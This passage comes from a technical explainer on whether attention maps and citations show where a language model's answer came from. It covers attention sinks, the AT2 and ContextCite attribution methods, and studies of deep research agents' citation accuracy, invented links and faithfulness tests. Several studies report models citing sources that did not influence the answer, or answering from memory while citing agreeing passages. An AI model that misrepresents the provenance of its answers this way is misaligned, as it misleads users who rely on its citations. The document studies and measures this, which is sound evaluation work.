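Serrano and Smith next removed attention weights one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of gradient often took fewer removals than removing them from largest to smallest. This was true for more than half the texts in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

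#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. The component that computes the weights was trained together with the rest of the model, so the altered weights may be ones that no trained model would produce. The search also had many possible solutions, because the average film review had 179 words and there are many ways to combine 179 vectors into the same single score.

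The first test used a baseline that gives all words equal weight. On two news datasets, the models did almost as well without learned attention, with F1 scores of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one and 0.934 instead of 0.942 on the other. F1 combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right, and a perfect score is 1. Because such a model barely needs learned attention, we can learn little about attention as an explanation by altering its weights.

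They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when nothing else changes. For short film-review sentences, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot even though no one was trying to change them, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for that group less striking.

In the other two experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained complete adversary models to match the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then gave various sets of fixed weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, the simple model should do well.

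| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four.

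However, the adversary scored 0.905 on the full film reviews, about as well as the original model's 0.902, even though its attention weights were a poor guide to the useful words. A model can therefore predict well whether its attention is informative or misleading, and developers can train one to display misleading attention. A reader cannot tell from a single heat map which kind it shows.

Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the existence of other attention weights that would give the same output does not make the original weights meaningless. They did not show that attention is faithful, and they agreed that such adversarial weights should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation. They also did not overturn the finding that attention agrees only weakly with other importance measures in recurrent models, although Jain and Wallace acknowledged that those measures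 are not ground truth and that irrelevant words can lower the correlation.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined how much information each encoded vector carries about the output. With a BiLSTM and the type of attention used in most of the 2019 experiments, vectors with larger weights tended to be more informative, but the ranking was unreliable when weights were close together. Weights from the scaled dot-product attention in the formula above, which transformers use, were a poorer guide to how informative each vector was.

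### What changes in large language models

The first token of a prompt often gets the largest attention weight, whatever the token is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it can receive 20–50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later position can draw on it, while it never takes in information from any other token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks also appear in sequences of random tokens, so a bright first token on an attention map is not evidence about the meaning of the text.

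Sinks tend to have short value vectors, like token A in the example, so a map of raw weights exaggerates their effect on the output. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

Deleting the first column of the map isn't enough. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a DeepSeek model that behave normally until layer 22 and then become sinks. Deleting a sink also means rescaling the rest. If the sink had half the weight, every other token on the assistant's map would double in brightness, although the model hadn't changed. Abnar and Zuidema warn that, in models that generate text, rollout favours early tokens because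 more positions can draw on them, and they recommend correcting for this.

By the later layers, the vector at each position no longer represents only its own token, because it has mixed in information from others. The vector at the full stop in passage 2 may hold the date, the name of the tower or a summary of the sentence. The same mixing made BiLSTM attention hard to interpret, and a transformer repeats it in every layer. Once the model has written "1889" in its chain of thought, it can also copy the date from there into the final answer. A map of the final answer may then show almost no attention to passage 2, even if the date came from it.

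Some information doesn't move between positions. The residual connection carries a vector forward unchanged, and the feed-forward networks can add information the model learned in training. If the model learned in training when the Eiffel Tower opened, an attention map has no column for that fact. The weights still add up to 1 over the tokens in the prompt, so some passage will usually look like the source of the answer.

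### Learning which heads to trust

Attention maps are more useful when developers check them against ablation, which means removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the 2019 studies mostly used classifiers, and extends the question to models that generate text. It verifies that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

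Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablation to learn which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ (theta) and scores a piece of text by

score = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to the text)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Suppose a model has two heads. Head 1 copies facts and gives 0.60 to passage 2 and 0.10 to passage 3. Head 2 does something unrelated and gives them 0.05 and 0.70. Averaging the heads scores passage 2 at 0.325 and passage 3 at 0.40, which puts the wrong passage first. With coefficients of 2 for head 1 and 0 for head 2, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2.

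To learn the coefficients, the software takes an answer the model has already written and blocks the model's access to about half of the context tokens, chosen at random. It records how probable the same answer is without them, and repeats this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the changes in probability as well as possible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to trace a reasoning model's answers to its written reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did consistently better than gradients or averaged attention, and about as well as fitting a new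 surrogate model to many ablations of each example. Averaged attention did particularly poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, so the attention weights contained information that was lost when they were averaged.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, while the surrogate method needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore saves computation after roughly 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. They must be learned separately for each model, because the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

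These tests measure influence by the effect of removing text, which is also what AT2 was trained to predict. A more independent check used 4,000 questions that each require two passages out of several, most of them distractors. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

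*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its method averages each head's attention to an image region and learns to predict what would happen if the model could not use that region. The training features come only from cases the model answered correctly, so the method may be less reliable for explaining mistakes.

### What a map can be used for

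An attention map directly shows how a particular head distributed its weight. Developers can use it to study what heads do, for example to find heads that copy facts from a document or belong to the circuits behind citation markers. If a map of value-weighted contributions shows almost nothing from a token, that head drew almost nothing directly from that position in that layer, though the token's information may have arrived by another route.

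For an individual answer, a map can suggest what to test. If several heads give high weights to passage 2, the developer can remove the passage and see whether the assistant still writes "1889". With learned coefficients, attention can also narrow thousands of sentences down to a few worth testing. Without those coefficients or a follow-up test, a provider should not tell users that the highlighted passage produced the answer.

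An attention map can also direct readers to text they can judge for themselves. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and highlights the sentences with the most attention for each law. The model encodes each sentence separately before the attention layer, so each weight refers to one sentence and not a mixture of neighbouring ones. A lawyer can read the highlighted sentence beside the statute and decide whether the law applies, even if the model's prediction depended on something else.

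## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

A citation, like a highlighted sentence, points readers to text they can examine without access to the model. They can then judge citation support, which is whether the cited document backs the statement.

### How assistants produce citations

In one design, the model writes citations as it writes the answer. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI tells developers to give every source a label, such as "block1", and have the model put that label in a special marker next to the text it supports. Software then turns the markers into links. A label can stand for a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because whole documents leave the reader a lot to search and line ranges are harder for the model to get right.

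The software can compare each label with the list of sources and reject any that aren't on it. This check doesn't show whether the cited source supports the claim. For example, a citation to passage 3 for the Eiffel Tower's opening year would pass, even though passage 3 gives no dates.

Other systems add citations afterwards. In the default mode described in Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model finishes its answer and then links parts of it to documents. This is slightly slower, but the citations match the final wording better. A system can also run a second search for new evidence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes RARR, which searches the web for evidence on a finished answer and revises whatever it can't support. This can repair claims that had no source, but any source it attaches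 to an unchanged claim is a post-rationalisation.

A third design returns exact passages. The interface described in Anthropic's *Citations* splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model outputs a short reference to one or more sentences, and the interface copies their text from the document. Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the supplied documents, which rules out invented sources and misquotations. It does not guarantee that every claim will have a citation, so in an example that extracts fields from a document, it tells developers to check that each field has one.

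Web search interfaces often cite sources less precisely. Google's interface links part of the answer to a web page, so the reader has to find the relevant passage.

### Five checks, in order

1. **Split the answer into claims.** The assistant's answer about the bridge and the tower makes three: the two opening years and which came first. The order follows from the years, so it needs no source of its own.
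2. **Open each link.** A page that fails to load may have moved, may block automated visitors or may never have existed.
3. **Confirm that the page is on the subject.** This catches a link to the wrong Brooklyn or the wrong tower.
4. **Find the passage that backs the specific claim.** Names, dates, numbers and qualifications all have to match. Passage 3 gets through the third check and fails this one.
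5. **Look for claims with no citation.** The other retrieved pages may support them.

The fifth check sometimes finds a source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored almost as well for factuality as claims backed by their own citations (3.33 against 3.47). Claims with no support in any retrieved page were less factual. OpenAI's web search tool can return a full list of the pages consulted, which a checker can search for support.

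A claim can pass every check and still be false, because the source may be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore asks whether the source is adequate for the user's purpose. For medical advice, that depends on things like the study's design, date and patients. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

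### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. Suppose the user also asks for some background, and the assistant's answer makes these four claims:

| Claim | Passages cited | Passages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 | 1 | 1 |
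| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| The bridge hangs from steel cables | None | 1, 3 and 5 |
| The tower was meant to stand for 20 years | None | None |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%. A checker needs both numbers because an assistant could raise its precision by citing sources only for the claims that are easiest to support, and could raise its recall by citing every passage for every claim.

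The result also depends on how strictly the checker defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, measures precision by using a language model to decide whether a passage contains some key points of the claim or is almost unrelated to it. Passage 3 discusses the Eiffel Tower, so it might well pass. Precision would then be 100%, even though the passage doesn't contain the date.

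### Working links to pages that don't back the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran checks much like these on 14 models. Each model worked as a deep research agent, which searches the web many times and then writes a long report with citations. The 130 queries came from the DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp benchmarks. Software matched each sentence with its citations, fetched the pages and tested whether the links worked. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

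| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but fact-check rates ranged from 39% to 77%. Someone who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic will therefore miss most of the failures.

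Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check rate fell from 79% to 17%, with more than half of the drop occurring between 2 and 10 calls. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The link and relevance rates stayed above 92% throughout. They attribute the decline to information overload, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A report based on two tool calls may also contain few citations, which would make the starting rates imprecise.

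#### How far to trust the automated judge

A true claim can fail the fact check. The judge fails a sentence if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. The matching step can add failures because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A citation meant only for the last sentence could therefore produce several failures.

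Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact-check judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people.

Shortening the pages may also have skewed the results. For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, the judge would have failed any claim whose support came later in the page, though the opening paragraphs would usually have been enough to show that the page was relevant. Shortening could therefore produce the same pattern as poor citations. It could also contribute to the decline with more tool calls, if longer searches lead a model to cite details that appear late in long documents.

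The absolute rates may be too low, and rerunning the judge on full pages would show whether they are. The differences between models are probably more reliable because the same judge scored every model, although cutting pages short would lower the rate more for a model that tends to cite longer pages.

### DeepTRACE: comparing every statement with every source

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested nine public search assistants and deep research agents through their ordinary web pages. Each system was asked 303 questions, 168 on debated topics and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 2025.

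They split each answer into statements and had a language model, GPT-5 by default, judge whether each listed source supported each statement. This makes it possible to measure citations that an answer should have included. Three of their eight measures are the most useful here, and we can apply them to the four claims above:

- Citation accuracy is the same as precision, 2/3 or 67%.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting statement–source pairs that the answer cites. The last column of the table has five such pairs and the answer cites two, which gives 40%.
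- Unsupported statements are relevant statements that no listed source backs, cited or not. Only the claim about the tower's 20 years qualifies, which gives 25%.

The table shows some of their results.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
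| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Perplexity, search | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5, search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Deep research had much better citations than ordinary search with GPT-5. With Perplexity, it also improved citation accuracy, but far more of its statements had no support.

The figures for Perplexity's deep research are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so 58% citation accuracy means three or four accurate citations per answer. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, a label meant for introductions and other filler, so some of the judge's labels for this system are probably wrong.

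Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 support decisions and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. That is enough to distinguish a result of 79% from one of 31%, but not to rank systems that are a few points apart.

### Dead and invented links

A dead link may point to a page that has disappeared or to an address the model made up. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

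They first checked about 23,000 links from ten models' answers to 100 research queries. Between 5% and 18% of each model's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of its dead links were real pages that had gone offline. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy.

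A second test covered 168,021 links from three models' answers to expert questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share was 17.4% on healthcare and medicine questions.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates for invented links as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate those rates. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once it goes offline.

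Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations, in *Nature Communications*. According to Rao and colleagues, models without web access gave valid links only 40–70% of the time, while models with retrieval avoided invented links. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that the retrieval models' valid links still did not ensure fully supported answers.

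### Results on newer models

The models in these studies all predate GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests those generations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a narrower problem. It asks models whether anyone has already studied a research question, then checks whether each cited paper addresses that question as closely as the answer claims. An answer that overstates the relevance of a paper on a neighbouring topic can make a new idea look old, which is the same kind of error as citing passage 3 for a date.

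The newest models still made such errors, but they caught most of them when they checked the claims separately. On one set of questions with live search, the models other than Astra rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. The sample is small, and the 94–95% agreement the study reports is between models, not between models and people. Still, the result suggests that a separate check is worth running even when the same model wrote the answer.

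### Why the published rates differ

Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues report that DeepResearch Bench's own tests found citation accuracy of 78–94%, while the highest rate Onweller and colleagues found was 77%. The two tests covered different systems and also measured support differently. The other studies measured support in different ways too.

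| Study | Unit it counts | Questions | Who or what judges | Pages that block automated visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and citation | Research and web-browsing queries | Unnamed language model | Failed links |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Statement and source | Debates and expert questions | Language model, 0.62 correlation with people | Left out, with other unreachable pages (about 15% of links) |
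| Rao and colleagues | Link | Research queries and expert questions | Server response and web archive | Usually not counted as dead |

The unit matters most when one study counts supported statements and another counts fully supported answers. If every answer has ten statements, and each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the same assistant would score 90% in the first study and about 35% in the second.

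Blocked pages can also change a result. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, ten lead to blocked pages, and 72 of the other 90 support their claims. The support rate is 80% if we leave out the blocked pages and 72% if we count them as failures. In Rao and colleagues' second test, between 7% and 17% of each model's links returned a "forbidden" error, mostly from academic publishers. When they opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, though many were behind a paywall or other barrier. Reddit, which supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links, also limits automated checks. Counting all of those links as dead would have raised the model's dead-link rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

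A provider that wants to know how well its assistant cites sources can check by hand a sample of the assistant's answers to its users' questions. It should not rely on a rate from a published study. Along with the result, it can report what unit it checked, how it defined support and how it treated blocked pages.

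## Checking whether the answer came from the cited source

To find out whether the year 1889 in the assistant's answer came from passage 2, someone has to change the passages and see whether the answer or its citation changes. The result can be hard to interpret because the assistant may have several sources for the same fact, including its training.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

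- The cited document is one of those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally influenced the statement.

A support check covers only the first two. In their Berlin example, the model has document 1, which names Berlin as the capital of Germany, and document 2, which praises its nightlife. The model could arrive at a citation in three ways.

| What the model did | Cites | Supported? | Faithful? |
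|---|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Already had the answer, then found a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | No |
| Already had the answer, then found a document that mentions Berlin | 2 | No | No |

A careful reader would catch the last case, but the second passes every support check.

Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get the original answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

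### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for the answer, so they counted a citation to the altered passage as post-rationalisation.

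| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which were 63–70% of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

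In the main version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan plant four words in a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. As a control, they also run the same test without planting anything.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Citation moved to the altered passage | Without planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 371 | 14.0% | 0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 0% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 0% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 0% |

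The control is zero here by design because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, which always gives the same answer at the settings used.

How we count citations matters more when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. If we count a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cites the altered passage 79–90% of the time, but the figure is 100% without planting because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the answer already cited. If we count only citations attached to the claim itself, the figure is 11–20%.

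Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was reliably better than the original, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. However, the agents were given fixed passages and could not search, so the results may not apply to normal use.

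#### Why 57% is not a rate for ordinary citations

The 57% figure is the highest of three results from one model on one dataset. The passages in that test had words from the answer pasted into them, unlike ordinary passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that this condition was meant to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

The test also measures how easily planted words attract a citation, which is different from where the answer came from. The Qwen model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and changed only the citation. Conversely, a model that answered everything from memory and then cited the best supporting passage would score 0%, even though none of its citations were faithful.

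Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words because they were planted there, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. They have not checked by hand how often this happens.

### Changing the fact itself

Abbas and colleagues used the first of the two tests. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false number, and on memory if it gives the original.

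In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model gave the same date. In another, the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model answered 1977 and still cited three of them.

One study tested six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on questions from the ASQA dataset. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory rather than the passages. Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with size. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation did not show which source a claim came from.

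Small details of the test change these rates a lot. In the first version, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the correct year. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate also depended on how far off the false year was, at 4.6% for two to five years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, and Abbas and colleagues accept that part of what they measured is resistance to contradicting evidence.

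The test shows whether a model follows its memory or the passages when they disagree. For 220 claims, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original number without any passages, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. A model can therefore follow a passage that contradicts a fact it can recall. In ordinary use, memory and the passages usually agree, as they probably do on 1889, and the test doesn't show which one the model used in those cases.

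An automated support checker did no better than chance at identifying the claims a model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passages no longer supported the answers, but the checker failed to detect this. They argue that the failure is inevitable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain the result for these edited passages. A better checker might do well on them, but it still wouldn't help when the passages agree with the answer.

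### What triggers a citation marker

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to see what makes it cite. They asked each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. For example, the question might be "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

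They then copied selected internal values from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether an opening bracket, which starts a citation, had become more or less likely to follow the model's answer, relative to a full stop.

Much of the effect came from matching names. Early in its processing, the model registers that "Uganda" in the question also appeared in the document. The question's wording was identical in both runs, but copying just the internal values for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a shortcut that runs alongside answering, rather than because it used the document.

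They confirmed that the parts they identified affect citation. Strengthening those parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed how often the answers were right.

This would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation, but the evidence comes from one model in a very simple setting. With only one document and one fact, matching the name is nearly enough to cite correctly. The assistant has to choose between several passages that mention the Eiffel Tower, so it needs more than the name to pick passage 2. When van Dort and Heuss tried the same adjustment on questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. They also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not establish how separate answering and citing are.

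### Comparing cited sources with influential ones

Another approach is to hide the sources a model cites and see how much they mattered. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that accept documents, audio and video. It divides each input into units, such as a passage, an image or a second of sound, and scores each unit by the attention it receives in the last third of the model's layers while the model writes its answer.

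Researchers testing OmniTrace asked the model to cite its sources. They hid either the cited units or the same number of OmniTrace's top-ranked units, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell, beyond the effect of hiding random units. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding OmniTrace's units had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited ones for audio and 1.7 times for documents. For video, the effects were about equal.

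Some of the citations were clearly not based on the input. Of the 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

The result depended on the model. The parts of audio clips that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited again mattered less than those OmniTrace identified, but the passages and video segments the model cited mattered more. A provider therefore can't assume that one model's citations are as informative as another's, or that citations to text and recordings are equally informative.

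### Removing passages and what that can miss

OmniTrace needs access to the model's attention weights, but passage ablation doesn't. If the software can calculate the probability of a given text, it can keep the original answer and measure its probability with different passages in the prompt.

Suppose the search finds two passages, A and B, that both give the tower's opening year. The probability that the assistant answers "1889" is:

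| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "1889" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| A | 0.95 |
| B | 0.94 |
| A and B | 0.95 |

Removing passage A lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, and removing passage B doesn't change it. Someone who removes one passage at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the remaining passage keeps the probability high. But removing both lowers it to 0.30, so together they matter a great deal.

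Shapley values avoid this by averaging over both orders in which the passages could be added:

- A adds 0.65 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its value is 0.33.
- B adds 0.64 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.32.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with training data. If two copyright owners have nearly identical material, removing either one's data changes little, so a scheme that pays each owner based on the effect of removing only their data could pay neither of them.

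As *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes, the exact calculation is practical only for small numbers of documents.

Even the exact values don't show which passage the assistant read. An assistant that always took the year from A when both were present, and used B only as a substitute, could produce the same four probabilities. Memory can hide a passage's effect in the same way. If the assistant gave "1889" with a probability of 0.95 without any passages, removing them would barely change that probability, even if it had copied the year from one of them. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the assistant ignored a passage, though a large drop is good evidence that the passage mattered.

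This matters when software turns the results into labels. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) remove each passage in turn, generate a new answer, and compare its wording and citations with those of the original answer. The result gets one of four labels.

| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

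If the assistant cited both A and B, this method could label both citations as hallucinated, even though both passages support the answer. Faizan and Alharthi warn that "low influence" doesn't prove a passage had no effect.

One paper describes an answer in which a cited passage had little influence while seven uncited ones changed the output. But the cut-off between high and low influence is usually the median for that question, so about half the passages will count as influential even if all the changes are small. The full test of 7,405 questions also left out the removal step, because it takes about 11 runs per question with ten passages. The example shows that citations and influence can differ, but not how often they do.

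### ContextCite

When a prompt contains dozens of sentences, testing every combination is impossible. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates each sentence's effect from a small random sample of combinations. It works much like LIME, with sources, usually sentences, in place of features. Each random version of the context has a 50% chance of keeping any given source, and all versions count equally, however close they are to the original. The surrogate model predicts the log-odds of the original answer, or of one statement in it. Lasso sets most of the model's weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the sources' scores.

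Because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, the sparse model can be fitted using few versions of the context. The number needed grows mainly with the number of relevant sources, not with the length of the context. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests with two models on question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 versions matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time.

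The 32 extra runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. They can run in parallel, though, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

#### When its scores mislead

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fit poorly when many sources contain the same information. Passages A and B show why. Fitting the model to all four combinations, without the Lasso penalty, gives weights of about 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, which reflect the influence of both passages. But the model predicts a probability of 0.51 with neither passage, and the true probability is 0.30.

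More copies make this worse. If five sentences all give the year, a random version leaves out all five only once in 32 times on average. A sample of 32 versions has about a 36% chance of never leaving out all five, and the scores could then miss their joint effect completely. A useful test of the fit is to set aside a few extra versions and check whether the surrogate predicts them correctly.

Two other problems can arise even when only one source gives the fact:

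- A statement may depend on the source through an earlier statement. If the answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is 34, the source may get credit for the birth year but not the age.
- Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If "he" referred to Charlie, deleting the sentence about Charlie may make it refer to John.

ContextCite also did no better than chance when Abbas and colleagues used it to identify claims the model made from memory. They suggest that removing a passage and editing it measure different effects. Removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, while changing its date forces the model to choose between two answers. A low ContextCite score is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from memory.

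#### Cheaper methods

Later methods mostly try to reduce the number of runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time removal, partly by running a smaller model instead of the original, although smaller models gave less faithful scores. AT2, the method that learns which attention heads to rely on, moves most of the computation into training.

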